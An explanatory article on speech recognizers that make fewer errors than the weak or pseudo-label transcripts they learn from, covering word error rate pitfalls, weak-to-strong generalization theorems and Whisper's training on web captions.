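# Speech recognition models that exceed the transcripts they were trained on

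## How speech recognizers learn, and what it means to exceed the transcripts

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. A speech recognizer today is usually a single neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts. Careful human transcription is slow and expensive, so developers now train largely on lower-quality text, either captions found with audio on the web or transcripts written by another recognizer. This text contains mistakes, and ordinary training treats them as right answers. Some models still make clearly fewer errors than the text they learned from, while others make about as many or more.

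A gold transcript is a careful human transcript that researchers score a recognizer against. A weak transcript is text found with the audio, such as captions, which may be wrong, incomplete or out of sync with the audio. A pseudo-label is a transcript produced by a recognizer and used as training text. The recognizer that produced it is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student.

### From sound to text

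Recognizers first turn the recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper, OpenAI's recognizer trained on web transcripts, used 80 frequency bands and one measurement every 10 milliseconds in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, which gives 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. An encoder, a stack of neural-network layers, then converts the columns into a sequence of vectors that describe each stretch of sound in the context of the sound around it. The two designs that matter most for the evidence differ after this step.

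In the encoder-decoder design, a second network writes the text one token at a time, a token being a character, a word or a piece of a word. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), an early recognizer of this type, has the formula

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the audio, $y_i$ is the $i$-th character and $y_{<i}$ is everything written before it. At each step the decoder takes a weighted mixture of the encoder's vectors, with most of the weight on the stretch of sound that matters for the next character.

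Without $x$, the formula becomes $P(y_i \mid y_{<i})$, which is a language model. It gives the probability of the next piece of text given the text so far. This is why Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". They also trained it with the preceding transcript as extra context, hoping that this would help with ambiguous audio. If a speaker mumbles something between "ship" and "sheep" after "the farmer sheared the", the earlier words make "sheep" much more likely. But the decoder assigns probabilities to next words even when the audio carries almost no information, as in silence or heavy noise, and the most likely continuation may then be a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. Fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the audio is called a hallucination.

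The other design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), has no text-writing decoder. At every time step, the network outputs a probability for each character and for a special "blank" symbol. A fixed rule turns a string of these symbols, one per time step, into text by merging repeated characters and then dropping blanks. With an underscore for the blank, "CC_ATT" and "C_AA_T" both become "CAT". Training raises the summed probability of all the strings that produce the transcript. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that CTC models do not inherently learn a language model, because the probabilities at one time step do not depend on the characters already emitted. They often need an external language model, and the search procedure adds its score to the recognizer's own when ranking candidate transcripts.

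Both designs are in wide use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a running comparison of recognizers on shared tests. The open models it listed in March 2026 had 78 decoders (a few hybrid models count twice). Of these, 44 generate text token by token, including 12 that are large language models. Another 26 use CTC, and the remaining eight are transducers, which work through the audio frame by frame but also use their previous output. The text-generating models have the lowest error rates. The best CTC model ranks 34th, though it is many times faster.

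Whichever way the model produces text, training pushes it towards the transcript it was given. For an encoder-decoder student and a pseudo-label $\tilde y$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(\tilde y_i \mid x, \tilde y_{<i}).$$

Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* that every token in this sum counts as a target whether or not it is correct, and that a wrong word also serves as context for predicting the words after it. A student that fully minimized the loss would reproduce the teacher's errors, so a student that is more accurate than its transcripts has, in a sense, failed at the task the loss defines.

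### Counting errors

The standard score is word error rate (WER). A program finds the smallest set of word edits that accounts for the difference between the reference and the output, and then computes

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. Take the reference "the train to Leeds leaves at nine tonight":

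| Reference | the | train | to | Leeds | leaves | at | nine | tonight | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the | rain | to | Leeds | leaves | | nine | tonight | thanks |
| Error | | S | | | | D | | | I |

Three errors against eight reference words give a WER of 37.5%. None of them would make anyone miss the train, but writing "five" for "nine" would, and it would count as only one error.

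WER divides errors by the number of reference words, so insertions can push it past 100%. If someone says "yes" and the output is "thanks for watching the video", the one substitution and four insertions give a WER of 500%. Decoders sometimes fall into loops and repeat a phrase until they hit their length limit, and one such loop can noticeably raise the average WER on a small test set. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) counts any run of more than four successive insertions as four, on the grounds that one word repeated a hundred times does less harm to a reader than a hundred errors in different places.

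It helps to look at the three error types separately, because WER alone does not show which is most common. Kumar and colleagues tested a recognizer trained on audiobooks on telephone calls to a bank. Its WER was 66.44%, and insertions, or extra words, accounted for 42.18 percentage points of that.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The student is better than its training text" can mean several things, and each needs its own measurement against gold transcripts.

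| Claim | What to score |
|---|---|
| The student beats its training labels on the same audio | The labels and the student's output, both on the training recordings or a sample of them |
| The student beats the teacher on new audio | Teacher and student on recordings that neither model trained on |
| The student beats the teacher in one domain only | Teacher and student on new recordings like the training audio, and also on out-of-domain tests, whose recordings come from sources absent from the training data |
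| The student beats its own starting point | The student before and after training, on the same new recordings |

Beating its own starting point is the easiest of these for a model to achieve, and it is the weakest evidence that the model has exceeded its transcripts. In the bank-call experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained their audiobook recognizer on pseudo-labels from Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, and the recognizer's WER on test calls fell from 66.44% to 32.11%. But the pseudo-labels themselves had a WER of 26.42%, so the recognizer still seems to have ended up worse than the text it learned from.

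This comparison is uncertain because the two figures come from different recordings. The labels' WER of 26.42% was measured on the training calls, and the student's 32.11% on the test calls. The paper's apparent wins have the same problem. A second training method, which uses the pseudo-label only to grade outputs sampled from the student, brought the student's WER down to 12.17% with labels from the much larger Whisper Large-V3. Those labels had a WER of 14.61%, but the 2.4-point difference could arise if the six and a half hours of test calls were slightly easier than the 54 hours of training calls. With Tiny's labels, the same method reached 14.06% against the labels' 26.42%, and a 12-point gap is much harder to explain by easier audio. We would need the student's score on the training calls to establish that it beats its labels, and Whisper's score on the test calls to establish that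 it beats its teacher.

Scoring a student on its training audio can understate what it has learned, because it may have memorized the labels' mistakes on those recordings and still transcribe new recordings well. In the bank-call study, students trained in the ordinary way reproduced nearly 100% of the wrong words in their pseudo-labels.

Web captions come from many anonymous people, so nobody can ask them to transcribe a test set and compare their errors with the model's. Claims that a model exceeds its captions therefore have to rest on an estimate of how bad the captions are, or on comparisons with other recognizers and with professional transcribers.

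A student model can beat its teacher in one setting only, as Distil-Whisper Large v3.5 does. It is smaller than its teacher, Whisper Large v3, and was trained on that model's output. On the leaderboard's short English clips, nearly all under 30 seconds, Srivastav and colleagues report an average WER of 7.21% for the student and 7.44% for the teacher. On long recordings the student does worse, with 11.7% compared to the teacher's 11.2%.

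### Wins that come from the scoring

Differences of a few tenths of a point are common in this literature, and choices unrelated to recognizing speech can produce larger ones.

One such choice is text normalization, which rewrites the reference and the output in a common form before errors are counted, with lower case, no punctuation and one way of writing numbers. Some normalization is unavoidable. Radford and colleagues saw WER fall by up to 50 percent on several datasets once they normalized, usually because of a quirk such as a reference that put spaces inside contractions. They wrote their normalizer by looking for harmless differences that were counted as errors for Whisper. This could bias the normalizer in Whisper's favour, so they checked it against an independently written one. The two behaved alike on most datasets, but theirs favoured Whisper on three.

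Normalizers also make mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) gave Whisper's English normalizer the reference "It's twelve twenty-five" and the correct output "It's 12:25". The WER was 66%, because the normalizer turned the reference's time into "1225" and the output's into "12 25". They also showed that number formats can reverse a ranking. On European Parliament references with numbers spelled out, Whisper prompted to spell out its numbers had a WER of 8.38%, slightly better than unprompted Whisper's 8.46%, because its number format matched the references. After they normalized numbers on both sides, the prompted version was clearly worse, at 8.36% against 7.87%.

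This matters for students because formatting is one of the first things they learn from training text. Sedukhin and Kostin fine-tuned Whisper on a Russian set of voice messages and tracked its score on the matching test set. Against the original references, whisper-medium improved by around 3% WER in the first 800 steps with every normalizer they tried. They then re-annotated 500 test clips from scratch, listing every acceptable spelling and allowing unclear speech to match anything. Against those references, the improvement was 0%. As far as this test can show, the model had learned only the dataset's annotation style. They argue that random annotation errors penalize all models about equally and don't change their ranking, whereas a model can learn a consistent style.

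Transcripts with a non-zero WER often contain no error that a reader would recognize. In *mu-bench* (2026), native speakers of five language varieties rated transcripts of 300 utterances. Depending on the normalization, only 19% to 46% of the transcripts with a non-zero WER had an error that the raters recognized. Even with the best possible WER threshold, chance-corrected agreement with the raters (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.40 with Whisper's normalizer and 0.67 when a large language model normalized the text.

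Decoding settings, which control how a program chooses the output text from the network's probabilities, can matter as much. Radford and colleagues tested one Whisper model on seven sets of long recordings. Picking the most likely token at every step gave an average WER of 11.0%, and using several search heuristics lowered it to 10.0% without changing the model.

In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Kahn, Lee and Hannun, 2019), whether the student model beat its teacher depends on how the two are decoded. The teacher was trained on 100 hours of audiobooks with gold transcripts and wrote pseudo-labels for another 360 hours, and the student was trained on both sets. Without an external language model, the student had a lower word error rate than the teacher on clean test audio, 10.27% against 14.85%. But the teacher used an external language model when it wrote the pseudo-labels,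 which lowers its error rate to 8.06%, so the student alone does worse than the system that produced its training text. With the same language model, the student reaches 6.46% and beats the teacher again. Comparing the two with the same decoding seems fairer, though some of the student's gain presumably came from the language model through the pseudo-labels.

The reference may be wrong too. Kacprzak and Fraś found that two of the 130 recordings in a Polish parliamentary test set had transcripts that did not match the audio. Errors like these can hide a student's improvement over its teacher. Suppose 5% of the words in a reference are wrong in the same way as the teacher's output. A flawless student then has a word error rate of 5%, while a student that copies the teacher's mistakes has a rate of 0%. A similar distortion occurs when the reference comes from a recognizer. When *Too Good to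 Be True* (2026), a study of speech-enhancement software, replaced the ground-truth references with the recognizers' own transcriptions, measured word accuracy rose by roughly 2%.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare experiments with different teachers, researchers use the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined for text models. Since lower is better for error rates, the speech version is

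$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{WER}_\text{teacher} - \text{WER}_\text{student}}{\text{WER}_\text{teacher} - \text{WER}_\text{gold}}$$

where $\text{WER}_\text{gold}$ belongs to the same student design trained on gold transcripts of the same audio. Some invented numbers: the teacher scores 20% and the gold-trained student 10%. A student that scores 14% after training on the teacher's labels has covered 6 of the 10 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student at 20% has a PGR of 0. One at 22% has a PGR of −0.2, meaning that it is worse than its teacher.

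Speech researchers used the same ratio earlier and called it "WER recovery rate". For the student just described, Kahn and colleagues report 66.8% without the external language model, calculated as (14.85 − 10.27) / (14.85 − 7.99), and 41.8% with it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so a PGR means little unless the decoding settings are reported with it.

The formula also fails when the teacher is better than the gold-trained student, which can easily happen when a large teacher trains a small student. If the error rates are 8% for the teacher, 10% for the gold-trained student and 12% for the pseudo-label student, both differences are negative and the PGR is 2. The pseudo-label student then appears to have recovered twice the gap, even though it is the worst of the three models. In such cases the plain error rates are more informative.

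PGR is also hard to obtain because it requires gold transcripts for the whole training set. In practice, it exists only where researchers already had gold transcripts and withheld them from the student. No such set exists for the 680,000 hours of web audio used to train Whisper. The bank-call study has a gold-trained student, at 10.27%, but it scores the teachers on the training calls, so its figures do not yield a proper PGR either.

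## What theory says about students that correct their labels

Suppose a training set contains many recordings of the word "Leeds" that the student cannot tell apart. In 60% of them the label is "Leeds", and the other 40% are labelled with twenty wrong words, such as "leads" and "lease", at 2% each. The student has to assign the same probabilities to all these recordings, and its loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the label frequencies, which are 0.6 for "Leeds" and 0.02 for each wrong word. A program that outputs the most likely word then writes "Leeds" every time, so the student's output has a WER of 0% even though the labels' WER is 40%.

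This student has fully minimized its loss, yet it makes fewer errors than its labels contain. It corrects errors by picking the most likely word. If it instead drew words at random according to their probabilities, it would be wrong as often as the labels are.

Now suppose that 40% of the labels are right and the other 60% are all "leads". The student learns a probability of 0.6 for "leads", so it writes "leads" every time. Its WER is 100%, compared with 60% for the labels.

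Whether the right label remains the most common depends heavily on how the wrong labels are spread. With twenty equally common wrong words, the right label could fall to 5% and still be the most common, because each wrong word would have 4.75%. With shares this close, though, the student would need a huge number of recordings to identify the most common label. If there is only one wrong word, the right label needs more than 50%. An error is random if it varies between similar recordings, so that no single wrong answer dominates, and systematic if it recurs in the same form. Typing mistakes by thousands of different captioners are mostly random. A recognizer that always turns a rare surname into the same common noun makes a systematic error.

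Random errors cancel only if the student pools similar recordings. If the student can tell the "Leeds" recordings apart by a cough or a hum in the background, it can lower its loss further by memorizing each one's label, including the wrong labels. If it then treats a new recording like the most similar one in its training set, it will be wrong 40% of the time, as often as the labels are.

Which recordings count as similar depends on the student. If a teacher transcribes "Leeds" as "leads" only for Scottish speakers, a student that ignores accents will correct the error, because the correct labels from other speakers outnumber the wrong ones. A student that detects accents can learn to write "leads" for Scottish speakers, and so do worse than the student that ignores them.

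### Errors that the student cannot express

Several theorems make the idea of pooling precise. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), the models predict numbers rather than words. Write $E(a,b)$ for the average squared difference between the predictions of $a$ and $b$. The main result is

$$E(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le E(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{student}, \text{teacher}).$$

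The last term, called the misfit, is how much the student still disagrees with the teacher after training. The student therefore outperforms the teacher by at least that amount.

The geometric proof represents a model's predictions on all inputs as one point in space, with squared error as squared distance. The student's possible predictions form a region, and training on the teacher's labels moves the student to the point in that region nearest the teacher. If the region is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

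In a simple example, the truth is the point (0, 0) and the student takes the point on the horizontal axis nearest its teacher. A teacher at (3, 4) has a squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. Its student is at (3, 0), so the student's squared error is 9 and the misfit, its squared distance from the teacher, is 16. A teacher at (0, 5) also has a squared error of 25, but its student is at (0, 0) and has no error. If the teacher is at (5, 0), the student matches it exactly and has the same squared error of 25. In each case, the student keeps the horizontal part of the teacher's error and loses the vertical part, which it cannot represent.

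Three equally accurate teachers can thus produce very different students. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show this for squared loss and students whose output depends linearly on their labels. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student can do worse than its teachers because Li and Cai do not assume that it can express the truth. The simplest student they consider improves on its teachers only if it filters out more error than it would have had with perfect labels.

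No amount of unlabelled data can determine whether learning from a teacher's labels helps or hurts. In two constructed situations, the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, but the correct labels differ. Learning from the first teacher lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Telling the two apart requires some correct labels. For speech, this would mean that a developer needs at least a few gold transcripts to know whether training on a given teacher's output helps.

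Charikar and colleagues' inequality also assumes unlimited training data. Their second theorem relaxes this assumption and the assumption that the student can express the truth, but it adds error terms. In their synthetic experiments, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. On real data, the extra terms can be large. For one teacher on a set of molecular measurements, the teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, which can't be an upper bound on a squared error because squared errors are never negative. The student's actual error was 1.39.

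Disagreeing with the teacher also doesn't prove that a student has improved on it. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the one with the better internal representation of the data taught the other, the amount of disagreement measured how much worse the student was. The same may well be true of a small recognizer that departs from a large teacher's transcripts.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem concerns squared error, while WER counts wrong words. The "Leeds" example shows how much the two measures can differ. One can compute squared error in that example by writing each word as a list of numbers, with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other. The student's probabilities are then the average of the lists for its labels.

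| | 40% wrong, scattered over twenty words | 60% wrong, all the same word |
|---|---|---|
| WER of the labels | 40% | 60% |
| WER of the student | 0% | 100% |
| Squared error of the labels | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Misfit | 0.632 | 0.48 |
| Squared error of the student | 0.168 | 0.72 |

The theorem holds in both columns, since the student's squared error exactly equals the labels' squared error minus the misfit. But in the right-hand column the squared error falls by 40% while the WER rises to 100%. The student gives the right word a probability of 0.4 on every recording, which is closer to the truth on average than the labels, which give it a probability of zero 60% of the time. However, the program outputs only the most probable word, which is always wrong here. Charikar and colleagues say that their results do not cover classification, the task of choosing among fixed answers, and that whether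 errors are random or correlated might matter there.

### When copying an error is costly

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) deals with classification directly. The teacher was a crude rule for film reviews. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label.

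A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, including its errors, by putting all its weight on the two words. The student in the experiment was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. If this student copies a wrong label, it will tend to give the same wrong label to paraphrases of the review. The rule labelled many of those paraphrases correctly, so copying the error raises the training loss on them.

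The theorem turns this into two assumptions. One, called expansion, is that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, with a number $c$ measuring how well the two groups connect. The other is that the student gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels within a class, which has to be below one half, and $D$ the share of labels that the student disagrees with. For a student that is perfectly consistent between neighbours, the bound is

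$$\text{student error} \le D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

With $c = 0$, the bound is trivial, because the student's errors cannot exceed its disagreements with the labels plus the label errors. If $c is large enough, the second term is negative and the bound can fall below $\alpha$. When it does, the student must have corrected some labels.

The student was more accurate than its labels on negative reviews but not on positive ones. Among negative reviews that the rule labelled, 11% of the labels were wrong, and the student's error was 4% in the worst of five runs. Among positive reviews, 33% of the labels were wrong and the student's error was 35%. The measured $c$ was 0.85 for the negative reviews and only 0.50 for the positive ones. The student disagreed with 29% of the labels on positive reviews, but these disagreements mostly did not improve its accuracy.

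Lang and colleagues call this effect pseudo-label correction. They distinguish it from coverage expansion, which is good performance on examples that received no label. On reviews that had no label because neither word appeared more often than the other, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Similarly, if developers drop a speech recording because its transcript looks unreliable, the student may still learn to transcribe others like it.

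They also point out that errors in pseudo-labels can be effectively random for the student, even though the teacher model always gives the same input the same label. This can happen if the teacher mislabels some recordings but not others that the student treats as neighbours. In speech, neighbours might be the same words spoken in another voice or recorded on a worse microphone, and methods such as hiding parts of the spectrogram during training push a student towards treating them alike.

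### Where the filtering comes from

The theorems so far assume that the student has certain limits. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three mechanisms by which training produces them.

One explanation is that the student makes up for a badly tuned teacher. In this analysis, the teacher and student both use ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and adds a penalty to the loss, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger $\lambda$ makes the model follow individual labels less closely. The best $\lambda$ for the teacher is the variance of the noise in its gold labels times the number of features, divided by the number of gold examples. With a variance of 1, 100 features and 200 examples, this is 0.5. If the teacher's $\lambda$ is 0.5 or more, the student cannot beat it with any $\lambda$.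 If the teacher's $\lambda$ is smaller, the teacher has fitted some of the noise, and the student's penalty can remove part of it. When the student has more pseudo-labelled examples than features, it beats the teacher with any sufficiently small $\lambda$. When it has fewer, its $\lambda$ has to lie in a middle range, and sometimes no value works.

Tuning the teacher better could also have produced this type of gain. That seems relevant to speech experiments that use a quickly trained teacher.

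A student can also outperform an optimally tuned teacher if the penalty on its weights suits the task better than the teacher's. For example, the penalty can shrink the weights of irrelevant features and constrain the others less. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a better architecture or better pre-training could have the same effect.

In the remaining mechanism, the task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The teacher learns only the easy part. A student that already has the hard part from pre-training learns the easy part from the teacher's labels and combines the two. This has been proved for small two-layer networks after a single training step on the first layer. The idea might also apply to a recognizer pre-trained on unlabelled audio, which may already separate the sounds of a language well and mainly need the labels to learn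 spelling.

How much the student improves on its teacher also depends on how long it trains. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth of its earlier value. The improvement can shrink or disappear if training stops at a different time or the targets are more complicated.

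More pseudo-labels do not always help. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a teacher and a student of the same type, both trained to convergence with no regularization penalty. The student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of pseudo-labels, because too few give it too little signal and too many make it reproduce the teacher's noise. In this model, the limited number of labels filters out the noise. A student whose own structure did the filtering would not have this problem, so we can't infer from the theorem whether a recognizer trained on another 100,000 hours of pseudo-labels will get better or worse.

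*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the distinction between random and systematic error. If the teacher were trained many times on different samples of gold data, the average prediction on any one input might be off, which is called bias, and the individual teachers would scatter around that average, which is called variance. Xu and colleagues prove that if the student matches the average of the teachers that could have led to it, its expected error equals the teacher's minus the misfit. Such a student keeps the bias but not the variance. The proof does not require a convex region or a student that can express the truth, and a version of it covers cross-entropy, the loss that recognizers usually minimize.

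It is less clear why a student that sees one teacher's labels should approach an average over teachers it never saw. This has been proved in one case, a ridge regression in which the student is much larger than the teacher and there are fewer pseudo-labels ($n$) than teacher parameters ($d$). If the teachers have variance $B$, the guaranteed reduction in squared error tends to $B(1 - n/d)$, which is half the variance when there are half as many pseudo-labels as parameters. The guaranteed reduction falls to zero as $n$ approaches $d$, because the labels then determine this particular teacher, including the ways it differs from the average.

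Xu and colleagues' experiments on text support part of this. Students trained on the averaged labels of several teachers had a lower test loss than students of one teacher, mostly because of lower variance. But making the student larger mainly reduced its bias, which was the bigger part of the error. Reducing variance does not obviously explain this drop in bias, and Xu and colleagues write that a fuller explanation will probably have to include what the student learned in pre-training.

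Variance in their sense also differs somewhat from random error, because it includes mistakes that one teacher makes consistently. A teacher whose training sample contained "leads" unusually often may write it for "Leeds" in thousands of recordings. Averaging over many teachers would remove this error, but it is systematic for a student with only that teacher.

### When the gain fails

Most of these results assume that the teacher labels the kind of data it learned from. In speech, the teacher often labels a different kind, as when a recognizer trained on audiobooks labels telephone calls. Two studies drop the assumption, and both find that the student can then lose its advantage.

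Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study data with a majority and a minority group. For example, if most cows are photographed in pastures and a few elsewhere, a model may learn to rely on the pasture. The minority's share of the teacher's gold data can differ from its share of the data that the teacher labels. In their regression model, if the two shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough pseudo-labels. If they differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited pseudo-labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Suppose the minority is speakers with a certain accent, who make up 10% of the gold data. The squared difference is 0.01 if they make up 20% of the data that the teacher labels, and 0.09 if they make up 40%.

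Experiments on real images matched the theory. Liu and colleagues repaired much of the damage by retraining the student only on the examples where it was most confident after the first round, which is a form of filtering.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 types of corruption. They then trained a stronger student model on these labels and tested it on the same type of corruption. The student did worse than its teacher for 11 of the 19 types. A plausible reason is that each type of corruption leads the teacher to the same few wrong answers, though the experiment did not test this. They also found that teachers that differ only in their random starting point vary more in accuracy under such shifts. Their remedy uses several teachers, starts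 with the examples they all agree on, and learns during training how much weight to give each teacher.

If shared errors are what defeats the student, then a teacher whose mistakes differ from the student's own should be more useful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this on language models. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, since two models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. They therefore used

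$$\kappa = \frac{c_\text{obs} - c_\text{exp}}{1 - c_\text{exp}}$$

where $c_\text{obs}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, and $c_\text{exp}$ is the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Goel and colleagues paired four small teachers with three larger students on 15 tasks, for a total of 180 training runs, and measured the similarity of each pair, $\kappa$, before the student saw any of the teacher's labels. The more similar the two were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because a teacher that is much more accurate than the untrained student differs from it more and also has more to teach. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted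 for about 12% of the remaining variation. Liu and colleagues' theory also predicts larger gains when teacher and student represent the data differently.

The gain in this correlation is the student's improvement over its accuracy before training, but on average the students also beat their teachers. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the untrained students, 79.2% for the teachers, 82.5% for the students after training and 86.3% for students trained on gold labels. These averages give a PGR of 0.46.

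Goel and colleagues also measured separately how often the student corrected its teacher and how often it learned from it. On questions where the teacher was wrong but a gold-trained student was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It was right 42.2% of the time where the teacher was right and the gold-trained student was wrong, so the labels also carried knowledge that gold training had not brought out. They acknowledge that these results are correlational, and the results come from tasks with fixed answer options. Computing $\kappa$ for free-running transcripts requires first deciding what counts as the same mistake.

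### What changes with speech

None of these theorems covers speech recognizers trained in the usual way, which output a sequence of words, have all their layers trained at once, and are scored by counting word edits. The theorems suggest explanations for what happens in speech but don't prove them.

The frequency argument can still hold for long labels. If each word in the label for a ten-word sentence is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and is otherwise one of twenty equally likely wrong words, the whole label is right only about 0.6% of the time. But any particular label with one wrong word is thirty times rarer than the correct one, and labels with more errors are rarer still, so the correct sentence is the most common label. A student could in principle recover it even though almost every label contains an error.

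Errors within a real transcript depend on one another, which can make them easier or harder for a student to correct. A caption that is several seconds out of sync gets nearly every word wrong, but its words have no fixed relation to the sounds, so other recordings of the same words can outweigh it. Captioners who leave out "um" and "er" make far fewer errors, but they make the same ones, so a student trained on their captions will learn to leave these out too. In an encoder-decoder model, wrong words also serve as context, so the student has to combine evidence across contexts as well as sounds.

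A word may also have too few labels for the correct ones to outnumber the errors. Common words occur millions of times in a large training set, but a surname may occur only three times, all in one programme with one captioner. A label set's WER does not show how its errors are divided between common and rare words. Researchers could use a sample with gold transcripts to count how often the most common label for a word is correct, which would be more relevant to the frequency argument than WER.

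## Models trained on transcripts from the web

Web captions come fairly close to the case in which a model should, in theory, exceed its transcripts. Many thousands of people write them and make different mistakes, and any common word occurs in an enormous number of recordings. Whisper is the best-known test of whether this is enough. Radford and colleagues gathered 680,000 hours of online audio that already had accompanying text. Of this, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 hours paired foreign speech with an English translation, which leaves about 438,000 hours of English speech with English text. They left the wording, capitals and punctuation unchanged.

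### Choosing the captions

The raw collection contained many bad transcripts, so Radford and colleagues wrote several filters, including some to detect captions produced by an older recognizer. Research on machine translation had shown that training on a mixture of human and machine-generated text can make a system worse, and they did not want Whisper to learn to imitate a recognizer's output. Such output is often easy to spot. It may lack commas, question marks and paragraph breaks, or be entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, which is rare in human transcripts.

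Another filter used one program to identify the language of the speech and another to identify the language of the text. If the languages differed, the researchers dropped the pair, unless the text was English, in which case they used the pair as an example of translation. They also removed near-duplicate transcripts.

They then cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the words whose timestamps fell inside it. A caption that runs a few seconds late therefore puts some words in the wrong segment. They kept a fraction of the segments without speech so that the model could learn to mark them as silent.

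After training a first model, they filtered the data again. They computed the model's error rate against the captions from each source and inspected sources by hand, prioritizing large ones with high error rates. Many of these had transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were out of sync with it, and some had machine-generated captions that the earlier rules had missed. This step worked because the first model had not learned to reproduce the bad captions. That is only weak evidence that the model corrected errors in its training transcripts, since no model can predict text unrelated to the audio.

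### The worry about a ceiling

Radford and colleagues worried that accuracy would "saturate at the inherent quality level of the dataset", which might be far below human accuracy. They also thought larger models might learn more of the data's quirks and do worse on recordings from elsewhere.

To check, they trained models with between 39 million and 1.55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Larger models did better at translation and at recognizing speech in languages other than English. On English the gains became small, but accuracy on outside test sets did not fall, which it would have done if the larger models had mostly learned quirks. *OWLS* (2025), a later study of open models, went up to 18 billion parameters and 360,000 hours of speech. Its larger models had lower error rates both in languages with a lot of training data and in those with little.

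Radford and colleagues also trained one medium-sized model on fractions of the data. The English figures are averages over 12 test sets.

| Hours of training data | English WER | WER in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

English WER falls by 20.6 points over the whole range, and 19.6 of these come before 54,486 hours. The models may have needed longer training or more parameters to benefit from the full set, or English accuracy may have been close to human level already. A ceiling set by caption quality would also flatten the curve, and these figures alone can't rule one out.

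In other languages, accuracy seems to have been limited more by the amount of data. Across languages, WER on a test of read sentences roughly halved with every 16-fold increase in training hours. This trend accounted for 83% of the variation in log WER between languages.

The best-known result compares Whisper with a model trained on gold transcripts from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that many researchers train and test on. That model is a version of wav2vec 2.0, a network first pre-trained on unlabelled audio. It and Whisper Large V2 both have a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. On 13 other test sets, the LibriSpeech model's average WER is 29.3% and Whisper's is 12.8%. Whisper's relative reduction in errors, calculated for each set and then averaged, is 55.2%. The difference is largest on collections unlike audiobooks. On Common Voice, in which volunteers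 read sentences into their own microphones, WER is 29.9% for the LibriSpeech model and 9.0% for Whisper. On LibriSpeech's harder test recordings, WER is 6.2% for the LibriSpeech model and 5.2% for Whisper.

Weak transcripts of varied audio can be better training material than gold transcripts of one kind of audio. But the comparison changes both the audio and the transcripts, and gold transcripts of Whisper's 680,000 hours might have produced an even better model. The comparison also doesn't show whether Whisper is more accurate than the captions it was trained on.

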